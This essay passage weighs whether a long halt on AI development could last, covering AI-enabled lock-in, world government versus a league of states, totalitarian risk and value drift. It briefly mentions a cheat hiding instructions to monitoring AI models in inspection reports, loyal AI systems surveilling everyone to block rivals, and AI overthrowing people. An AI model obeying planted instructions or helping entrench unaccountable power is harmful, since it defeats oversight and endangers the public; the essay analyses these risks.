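*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that past instability is weak evidence about the future, because the causes of that instability may disappear. It describes four overlapping causes. The last column of the table covers a world government without advanced AI.

| Cause of instability | Example | Effect of a world government |
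|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spain and its local allies conquered the Aztec Empire after about a century | Removes it |
| Aging and death | Communist policy changed after the deaths of Stalin and Mao | Almost none |
| Technological or social change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Can slow some changes |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers stage a coup | Can suppress weak rebels, but depends on the loyalty of its own forces |

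Under a world government, states would no longer invade one another, which would be a large change. People also could no longer compare their government with a better one abroad. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

But an empire without dangerous neighbors may still fall. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of Old World history in which growing rivals annex 70 percent of states. The other 30 percent collapse from within, after the elite grows too large for the positions available to it. The largest empires have few neighbors strong enough to invade them, yet they do not last correspondingly longer, and all of them eventually collapse from within. The model largely assumes this result,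 because it subjects all agrarian states to the same population pressures. It still shows how an institution protected from one cause of failure can fail from another, so removing a cause reduces the total risk by less than the share of past failures it explains.

Former states might also fight a civil war inside a world government. The government could prevent this by taking away their armies, but it would then depend completely on its own army. A treaty organization would not even remove the risk of foreign intervention, since its members would remain rivals.

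### Extreme stability depends on aligned AI

Finnveden and colleagues believe that once human-level AI is available, an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would create lock-in, where institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. The institution would need a permanent record of its goal, workers who never abandon that goal, and enough power to defeat any challenger.

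Computers already make it easy to preserve an institution's records. Suppose an institution stores five copies of each piece of data and goes by the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of corruption, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Adding copies reduces the error rate exponentially, and spreading them around the world protects them from local disasters.

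The workers would be AI systems, which do not age and would not plot to seize power if they truly shared the institution's goal. Because new experiences might change their goals, managers could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, managers could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts and have them vote. Copies that knew less about a situation could also supervise those that knew more. With enough loyal AI systems, the institution could watch everyone else and stop anyone from building a competing power.

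All this assumes that somebody has already aligned AI systems of roughly human ability. A halt is meant to give researchers time to learn how to do that, so a government cannot rely on such systems when the halt begins. Having copies of a system vote would not help if every copy had the same hidden fault.

Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial solution. They think lock-in requires only a relatively simple version of alignment. The AI systems would not have to exceed human ability, and their values could differ slightly from their creators'. A dominant institution could also ban unaligned systems, so the aligned ones would not have to compete with them and engineers could use slow and very expensive methods to check the AI systems' alignment. The institution would not need perfect stability at the start, because it could first make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to become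 secure for centuries.

A long wait could then have two stages. Human officials would maintain the halt until researchers had aligned human-level AI, and those systems would then help maintain it while researchers worked on superintelligence. If the first stage took 30 years, human institutions with a 1 percent risk of failing each year would have a 74 percent chance of completing it, much higher than their chance of lasting a thousand years.

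However, the government would have to build the kind of AI that MIRI and Aguirre want to forbid. Human-level systems could automate AI research, so anyone who stole a copy would have a shorter breakout time. The government would also have to know that the systems were aligned before it gave them power over its inspectors and soldiers. If it were wrong, a misaligned regime could become as stable as Finnveden and colleagues expect an aligned one to be.

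### Weaker AI, surveillance and longer lives

Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas, or the right combination of other technologies, would be enough for extreme stability, but their detailed argument is about human-level AI.

AI models still permitted under a halt could compare chip sales with electricity records, read inspectors' reports and flag anything odd. The authorities would then need fewer people to find hidden projects. But a cheat could hide instructions to the models in a report. Human officials would also have to act on the warnings, so the government would still depend on their loyalty.

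Better surveillance could expose rebels earlier, but the people who control it might be the ones planning a coup. Surveillance also cannot make supporters defend their government. East Germany had one of the densest networks of informers in history, but its government fell within weeks in 1989, once its leaders and Moscow decided not to crush the protests.

Longer lives might solve the problem of succession, in which a new leader has different aims from the old one. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that, without aging, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

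Chinese history supports Sandberg. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that half of all emperors' reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended within 10 years. An emperor who had ruled for a long time was no more likely to lose the throne in the following year than a new one. If old age had ended most reigns, that risk should have risen with time.

Caplan and Sandberg could both be right. Most dictators lose power before they die of old age, but Stalin and Mao were secure enough to rule until their deaths. A world government that had already dealt with coups and invasions would be more like their regimes than like the average dictatorship, so it would gain more from its rulers living longer.

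With all these tools, a world government might get its yearly risk of failing well below that of an ordinary constitution. If that risk were 1 percent, a 30-year halt would have a reasonable chance of lasting. But no large state in history gives good reason to expect a yearly risk of 0.07 percent without aligned AI.

### Caplan and Hanson on governments that last too long

Caplan is more worried about a world government that lasts. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", quoted in a post on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork. He also argues that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could be "paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism."

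Earlier totalitarian regimes were terrible but fairly brief. In *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It), Caplan recalls that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals, and might also have better surveillance, longer-lived rulers and successors screened for loyalty.

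*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, offers some reassurance that lasting global totalitarianism would require several unlikely events. A totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then make its power permanent. But a world government created to enforce a halt would already have that dominance, so anyone who later seized it would not have to conquer the world.

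Writing for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin considers a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the chance of this happening within a century at 37 percent, but the correct figure is 63 percent, because 37 percent is the chance that the government remains a democracy. Not every dictatorship would be totalitarian, and Somin thinks the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's founding would be far below 50 percent.

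Caplan's 5 percent includes futures in which no world government forms, so his estimate for a world that has one must be higher. Suppose it were 20 percent, and that a world government would remove a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI. Anyone who considers a thousand years of totalitarian rule more than half as bad as extinction would then have reason to oppose a world government. If the risk from AI were 50 percent, even someone who considers the two equally bad would have reason to support one. A person who puts the risk at 10 percent therefore has reason to look for a global authority with weaker powers than MIRI would accept.

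Robin Hanson instead fears that a competent world government could be more dangerous than an incompetent one. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that existing forms of government seem unable to manage a whole world, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. The competent government he has in mind is a futarchy, a system he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and keeping its residents content might prevent rivals from arising while humanity slowly dwindled toward extinction.

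A government enforcing a halt would face the same problem with its goal. If it promoted officials for every year without a forbidden training run, they would become very good at catching cheats. They would also have a strong reason to reject evidence that alignment was solved, because lifting the ban could only hurt their record. An incompetent agency would be less likely to prolong the halt unnecessarily, but also less likely to catch a secret project.

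Hanson worried that a world government might choose mass suicide. One commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, replied that a new mood has to last for years before it produces a majority in Congress. Such delays protect against a sudden panic, but they are much less useful against a slow change that each generation of officials considers normal. Another commenter argued that war between states is the main cause of mass destruction, and that a world government is needed to end it.

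### Federal, limited and expiring powers

Somin thinks a few major powers could solve most global problems by cooperating. When only a few countries matter, each knows that the arrangement will fail without it, so none can expect to benefit while the others do the work. People could still move between countries and compare their governments. But an arrangement between two powers ends if either leaves. If each had a 2 percent chance of leaving every year, the arrangement would have only a 30 percent chance of lasting 30 years.

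A federal world government might last longer if it had power only over chips and AI research and left everything else to states. Somin doubts that such limits would hold, because central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have grown more powerful over time, especially in crises. A halt would also create pressure to expand the government's powers, because algorithmic progress would force even officials who didn't want more power to ask for it.

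The table illustrates the choice between a world government and a league of states, with invented risks that stay the same every year.

| | World government | League of states |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of collapse | 0.3% | 3% |
| Yearly risk of becoming a tyranny | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Intact after 30 years | 74% | 39% |
| Collapses within 30 years | 8% | 59% |
| Becomes a tyranny within 30 years | 18% | 2% |
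| Average time intact, out of 30 years | 26 years | 19 years |

The world government is nearly twice as likely as the league to complete a 30-year halt, but on average it provides only seven more years of research. A collapse would probably restart the race, though researchers would keep what they had learned, whereas a tyranny might be permanent. On these figures, the league is better for someone who thinks 19 years of research would provide most of the benefit, and the world government is better for someone who expects disaster unless the halt lasts all 30 years.

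Powers that expire would reduce the danger of tyranny if officials obeyed the expiry date. If a halt must be renewed every ten years and each renewal has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, the halt has an 81 percent chance of lasting 30 years and a 39 percent chance of lasting a century. This is equivalent to about a 1 percent risk of ending each year, so expiry dates suit a halt of a few decades better than a very long one.

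Leaders do not always respect expiry dates on their power. Elkins and colleagues describe how Getúlio Vargas, who could not run again as president of Brazil in 1938, declared the constitution void in 1937 and replaced it. Presidents in Peru and Venezuela extended their terms with new constitutions in the 1990s. But Mexico's limit of a single presidential term has lasted since 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute largely to the enormous legitimacy of its constitution. An expiry date for a world government would need similar public support, and probably also members with enough independent power to enforce it. Those members could also use that power to break the halt.

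### Keeping the institution without losing its purpose

An institution can also survive but stop doing what its founders created it to do. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as alive until someone formally replaces or suspends it, even if the government ignores it. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got around term limits by amending their constitutions, which otherwise stayed in force. The flexibility that helps a constitution last can also weaken the rules it was meant to protect.

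The founders' purpose is not always worth keeping. Augusto Pinochet's government wrote Chile's 1980 constitution to give dictatorship a legal form, and Chileans later amended it and used it to run a democracy. In the University of Exeter's announcement of the study, Scheffer says that societies that came through crises and lived much longer "had to reinvent themselves in the process." A study of longevity counts a state that reinvents itself as a survivor, but its leaders may no longer care about a ban that its founders considered essential.

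A halt could gradually lose its purpose. Governments might exempt military laboratories, inspectors might start approving training runs out of habit, or an agency might keep the ban going mainly to protect its budget. If the yearly risks of collapse and of losing its purpose are each 1 percent, a halt has a 55 percent chance of avoiding both for 30 years and a 13 percent chance of avoiding both for a century.

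Finnveden and colleagues call this problem institutional drift. It happens partly because written instructions carry little information. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral dilemma created by new technology. An institution with advanced AI could store whole minds that understood its goals and consult them about new cases. Without such AI, later officials would have only the text, the founders' explanations and their own judgment.

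The founders of a halt could write precise rules, such as MIRI's compute limits, which go out of date, or general ones, such as Miotti's ban on superintelligence, which later officials must interpret. They could also combine the two and record the reason for each limit, along with examples of difficult cases, so that their successors would know a limit's purpose when changing it.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every change except those that come from a process it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A halt would have to survive the election of a party impatient to end it, yet end when researchers had good evidence that alignment was solved. The agency that runs the inspections would be a poor judge of that evidence because its staff's jobs would depend on the halt. Panels of scientists from several countries could judge it instead,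 if they had no part in the inspections and nothing to gain from building superintelligence. But few experts would meet both conditions after decades in which alignment research had existed mainly because of the halt.

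## How cultural change and value drift affect a long wait

Most of those experts would have grown up during the halt, and so would the officials who asked for their advice. If adults were spread evenly across ages 18 to 80, then after ten years 16 percent of them would have been children when the halt began. After 30 years, 48 percent would have been children or not yet born when it began, and after 62 years all of them would.

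Value drift is change over time in what a person, institution or society values, whether or not anyone would endorse the change. During a long pause, people might stop wanting the pause and end it too early. They might also keep the pause until researchers had solved alignment, but then give the AI goals that the people who began the pause would have rejected.

Even a perfect technical solution would not prevent the second outcome, because an aligned AI does what its designers or users intend. If governments had stopped AI research in 1826 and researchers had solved alignment in 2026, the AI would serve the people of 2026. A reader commenting on Hanson's *Abstraction Worsens Drift* observes that most people in 1500 would be horrified to see women voting and owning land, a black president, and gay people living openly. Few people today regret that no machine enforced the values of 1500 or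 1826. But a halt from now until 2226 would put us in the position of those earlier people, and we cannot know whether we would see the changes as progress.

Support for a halt could collapse within an election or two, while basic values usually take generations to change. Trying to prevent one of these changes can also make the other worse. If schools taught every child that superintelligence was evil, the halt might last longer, but as adults those children would be worse at judging the evidence on when to end it.

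### How individuals and generations change

In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. Attitudes can shift like this because adults change their minds or because people with the old view die and younger people with a different one replace them.

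Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared these explanations by turning each into a model. Let *y*ₜ be a person's answer to a question at time *t*, and *v*ₜ the effect of recent experience:

- Active updating: *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ. An experience moves the person to a new position, which becomes the starting point for the next answer.
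- Settled dispositions: *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ. The person has a fixed tendency *U*, formed early in life, and returns to it after any temporary change.

The same people answered the same survey questions three times, two years apart. If people update their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, but if their dispositions are settled, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

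One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If those changes were only temporary or mistaken, about 129 people should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change.

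Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions and scales in this way, using interviews from 2006 to 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of them. For most, less than 1 percent of the sample changed in a lasting way, and the share never exceeded 5 percent. On a few questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, lasting change occurred only among people aged 30 or younger. Gay rights was an exception, as people updated their views on all six questions about it. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that the issue's prominence in those years made more people than usual open to revising their views.

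The method does not measure any shift that moves everybody equally in one direction. Small changes also add up. If a different 1 percent of adults changed their minds every two years, 15 percent would have done so after 30 years. That is still much less than the 48 percent who would have joined the adult population by then, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust this picture. A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the same survey found even stronger support for settled dispositions. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six panels that followed people for much longer, cites growing evidence that adults change their attitudes after important life events. Four years is a short time in which to observe events such as marriage, emigration or loss of faith. *Quantifying the Importance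 of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much.

If support for a halt behaves like most of the attitudes in the survey, people who were 20 when AI agents attacked Hugging Face will still be wary of AI at 50, and support will fade mainly as they retire and die. That would help a halt last 30 years but not 80. However, attitudes to AI may change more like attitudes to gay rights. AI is a prominent issue on which well-known people have changed their position, as Amodei did between 2023 and 2026, so support for a halt could rise or collapse within a few years.

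### Whether the world's values are converging

The General Social Survey covers only the United States, but an agreement between rival states also depends on how their societies change relative to one another. The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of adults around the world since 1981. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson discusses an analysis of the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 of its questions up to 2022. The researchers measured how far apart the national averages were in each survey round.

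The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Variation between countries grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. All four questions concern the individual's freedom from the group. Rich Western countries became much more permissive on them, while the averages for Asia and Africa hardly changed.

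Growing wealth does not seem to change values in the same way everywhere. Output per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. In some other countries, views moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent, while among Pakistanis it rose from 32 to 49 percent.

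Meanwhile, neighboring countries became more alike, so the world has been separating into regions with different values. The separation has slowed since about the fifth of the survey's seven rounds, and the average trend across all 40 questions is modest. Forty years of data also cannot show whether this is a long-term tendency or a feature of the decades around the end of the Cold War.

If the trend continued, it would complicate the end of a halt more than the halt itself. The US and Chinese governments could agree to prevent extinction even if they disagreed on social questions such as divorce. But once researchers had solved alignment, the two governments would have to decide whom the AI should obey and what it should leave people free to do. Those decisions depend partly on how they weigh the individual against the group. A wait of several decades might therefore improve the technical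 solution but make it harder for them to agree on how to use it.

### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson has the opposite worry, that the world's cultures have become too similar. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk he gave in 2024, he holds that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. A firm can try a new accounting method by itself and drop it if it fails, but nobody can test a new norm about marriage or child-rearing alone, because such norms depend on what everyone else does. A harmful norm therefore disappears mainly when the culture that holds it shrinks or dies and others take its place.

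In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that this process worked well until about 300 years ago. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived largely apart and were reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease soon eliminated those that adopted harmful norms. Since then, he writes, three things have gone wrong:

- Variety has fallen. Peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national cultures, and then to a single elite culture that spans the world.
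- Selection has weakened. Peace, health and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates take centuries to have much effect.
- Change has become faster. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, and societies admire activists who push for new norms with little regard for whether those norms will help the culture survive.

He thinks norms drift away from anything that would help a society last as a result. Some of this drift is random, and some is a return to the ways of hunter-gatherers now that the pressures that turned them into farmers have relaxed. This return brings more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less work, war, religion and fertility. He considers low birth rates the most plausible example of a harmful norm and lists mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation among the other candidates.

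A simple model shows how these factors interact. Let *x* be the distance between a culture's norms and those that would help it last. Each year, change adds *d* to the distance and selection removes a share *s* of it:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *s*)*x*ₜ + *d*

The distance eventually levels off at *d*/*s*. The table starts from a distance of zero, sets *d* to 1, and uses made-up values for *s*.

| Share removed by selection each year | After 30 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
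|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 259 | 632 |

Selection that is ten times weaker makes hardly any difference over 30 years, but over 1,000 years it leaves the culture more than six times as far from safety. So even if Hanson is right, weak selection is a minor problem for a halt of a few decades but a serious one for a long reflection. Faster change does harm on any timescale, because doubling *d* doubles every figure in the table.

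Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every 20 years, and he projects that they would dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, a group of 2 million would number 2 billion after 200 years and 8 billion after about 240. The people who directed a superintelligence in 2226 might then be descendants of groups that now keep their distance from much of modern life. The projection assumes that these groups keep having large families and lose few members as they grow. But a community of a billion could hardly stay as separate as one of a few hundred thousand. Hanson thinks they would eventually form a new world culture, which would begin to drift too.

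The survey evidence only partly supports his view. It contradicts the idea that ordinary people everywhere are adopting the same values, and he calls it "mildly good news". But he says that the remaining variety still seems far too low, that elites outside the West are probably much closer to Western values than their compatriots are, and that other people tend to follow their elites eventually. The survey's national averages cannot show whether he is right about elites, because they do not separate elites from everyone else.

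He also observes that the differences seem to have little to do with fertility. South Korea's values are far less permissive than Sweden's, yet its birth rate is even lower. Cultures that disagree about homosexuality can still share the habits that make their populations shrink. But the low birth rates may have other causes, such as the cost of housing and education, and the theory does not show that a shared elite culture is responsible.

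### What a world government would do to variety and selection

On Hanson's account, a world government would probably worsen two of the three problems. Officials from every region would attend the same meetings and copy one another, which would reduce variety. Wars and foreign rivals would disappear, leaving birth rates and migration as almost the only forms of selection. But the government might slow change by banning more capable AI, which could otherwise be the century's largest source of it.

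A government could try to protect variety by leaving schools, religion and family law to its members. Hanson thinks splitting the world into many small, insular, deeply different groups would help, but would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. During a halt, slower innovation would make the limits on chips last longer, because training methods would improve more slowly. But it would also slow alignment research, and inspectors would have to gain the trust of thousands of closed communities, any of which might be hiding a project.

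The government's goal would also matter. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that a highly competent government might prevent a decline if it had a long-term goal that a collapsing civilization could not achieve. But a collapsing civilization would achieve the goal of preventing superintelligence, because it would never build one. A halt would therefore need a second goal, such as a thriving population when it ends, which would give officials a reason to interfere in how people live.

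### Moral progress or drift

Many changes that Hanson regards as drift look to other people like improvements. One of his readers sees most of them as a shift from irrational norms to rational ones, partly because societies no longer need the old norms to succeed. If the US government had stopped all value drift in 1972, it would have preserved widespread support for a ban on interracial marriage. Today's values probably include similar mistakes that we cannot yet see, and a halt that froze those values would pass the mistakes on to the superintelligence. On this view, a long wait improves the values of the people who eventually direct the AI.

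Hanson replies, in a passage reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), that rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason" and come instead from cultural evolution. In "Mistaking Context for Virtue" (October 2026), he begins by asking readers to imagine giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and knowledge. If they would soon think as we do, our values may owe more to our circumstances than to better moral judgment.

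But a norm can be right even if people adopted it for poor reasons. Slavery is wrong even if someone turns against it only because machines have made it unprofitable. Hanson's standard, whether a norm helps a culture last, is a worse guide to morality than reason. Slavery, conquest and the subjection of women survived for thousands of years under the strong selection whose loss he regrets.

He answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This is a good argument for keeping birth rates high enough to sustain a population, but it doesn't justify restoring the other norms of 1700. A society could keep birth rates that high in many ways, including some that nobody has tried.

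Reflection can also correct errors by exposing conflicts among the values people already hold. In 1800, many Americans believed both that all men were created equal and that slavery was acceptable. When their descendants rejected slavery, they were being more faithful to the belief in equality. A long wait would leave time for many such corrections if people were free to criticize what their society took for granted, including the halt.

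### How to tell endorsed change from mere drift

People who want to allow progress but prevent drift need a way to tell them apart. They can ask whether the people who held the old value would have accepted the change if they had known the relevant facts and had time to discuss them freely. By this standard, learning that the children of interracial couples do as well as others is a good reason to stop objecting to interracial marriage, but losing a value because a government jailed everyone who defended it would be drift. This is a better test than whether people approve of the change afterward, because successful indoctrination would also produce approval.

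Nobody can run this test on people who have died, and philosophers dispute whether it is sound even in principle. The result may depend on which facts people hear first and who presents them. Some people also hold values that include a commitment not to be argued out of them. A devout believer may regard losing faith after years of reading skeptics as a disaster, even if the discussion was free. Anyone who insists that this change is an improvement is assuming that free inquiry matters more than faith.

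The dispute is also about what values are. If there are moral facts, a change is progress when it brings people closer to the truth, and informed discussion is only a means of finding it. One would then expect separate societies to converge as they learned more, as physicists in different countries do. The World Values Survey shows no such convergence on questions about individual freedom, but this is only weak evidence against moral facts, because the survey covers only 40 years and many of the societies restrict debate. If there are no moral facts, agreement after reflection may be the best standard available, and two societies could both reflect carefully and never agree.

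During a halt, surveys like the one Kiley and Vaisey used could provide some evidence of why norms were changing. If a norm changed because adults who had once rejected it came to accept it for good, arguments or experience probably persuaded them. If it changed only because a new generation held a different view, nobody needed to be persuaded. This difference doesn't settle whether the change was justified, since the young might still have had better reasons than their parents. But a government that controlled the schools and found almost no adults changing their minds would have reason to suspect that its own influence had caused the change.

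### Drift with and without a pause

Values would change without a pause too, and probably faster. In an older essay, Hanson recommended judging a future with AI by comparing it with one in which people had somehow prevented powerful AI forever. The same comparison is useful for a temporary halt. The comparison's first two columns follow from the arguments above, and the last is more speculative.

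| | Halt under a world government | Halt by treaty | No halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct cultures | Probably fewer | About as many as now | Fewer if most people rely on the same few AI models, more if AI systems form cultures of their own |
| Selection among them | Mainly birth rates and migration | Also some rivalry between states | Stronger, because groups that use AI well outgrow the others |
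| Speed of change | Moderate | Moderate | Much faster |
| Time to notice a bad change | Generations | Generations | A few years |

How far values move depends on how fast they change and for how long. If AI made values change five times as fast as they do now, six years without a halt would bring as much change as 30 years with one. A halt therefore would not necessarily result in people with less familiar values directing the superintelligence. It would also let parents argue with their children as values change and give institutions time to react.

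AI would also change values directly, by talking with people all day and helping to raise their children. One participant in an online discussion thought the risk of well-meaning AI corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from AI with bad intentions. A halt under MIRI's draft would not remove this influence, because people could keep using existing models. But those models would stay about as persuasive as they were when the halt began, which would give researchers a chance to learn how they affect users.

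If AI development is not halted, competition among AI systems could restore the cultural selection that Hanson considers missing, though not necessarily in a form that benefits humans. He expects human-level AI systems to compete until they earn only their running costs. They would add to cultural selection only if they were free to develop cultures independently of people. Norms that helped AI societies grow would then spread whether or not humans liked them, which is the kind of unchosen future that Assadi describes.

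### Barnett's argument that values always change

Some people doubt that a long wait could achieve what its supporters hope, because values drift over time. Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, distinguishes the people now alive, whom he calls "shumanity", from humanity across time. He argues that each generation's particular values die with it, while humanity continues with new ones. He does not think it obvious that AI systems would be a much worse replacement than future generations of humans. In both cases, he says, the people now alive lose their values and something else carries on. He also says that it would not be fine if everyone died.

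In an earlier online discussion, Barnett applied similar reasoning to the stakes of alignment. Claims that 10⁵⁰ or more future lives depend on it usually assume that superintelligence will lead to lock-in. Barnett doubted this because he expected many competing AI systems rather than a single one with a fixed goal. If values keep drifting, beings with alien values will eventually settle the stars even if researchers solve alignment first. Solving alignment would then only delay that outcome, and it would matter on a scale closer to curing aging for people now alive. He also thought that a permanent global regime strict enough to stop all drift might be worse than the drift.

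In Bostrom's case for patience, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of 10 million years. If value drift would make the future worthless by our standards after 1,000 years, the same reduction in risk is worth a delay of only ten years, which would greatly weaken his case.

One critic compared the situation to a ten-year-old about to be hit by a car, who has every reason to jump out of the way even though she will be a very different person in 20 years. Barnett answered that a better comparison would be a 90-year-old, who is close to death anyway. The critic also objected that people who change their values as they grow richer are quite different from an AI that overthrows them after its developers trained it to predict text or raise a share price.

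The critic's distinction seems right. Human generations overlap, so parents teach their children and the children can argue back. Successive generations also share bodies, needs and emotions, which probably limit how far their values drift. An AI trained on human writing might inherit some human values, but a system that had killed everyone would have shown that it lacked an important one. Barnett's comparison fits AI systems better if they lived alongside people and gradually succeeded them.

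His argument also weakens the objection that values would drift during a long halt. Someone who can accept AI systems as humanity's successors has little reason to mind that people in 2226 will think differently from us. The remaining drawback of waiting, that people now alive would die in the meantime, is unrelated to drift.

Barnett may be wrong about lock-in, and even a small chance of it could justify a long delay. If there is a 1 percent chance that a good outcome would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 100,000 years. But lock-in would also preserve whatever values the people in charge held when the halt ended, including any that had drifted.
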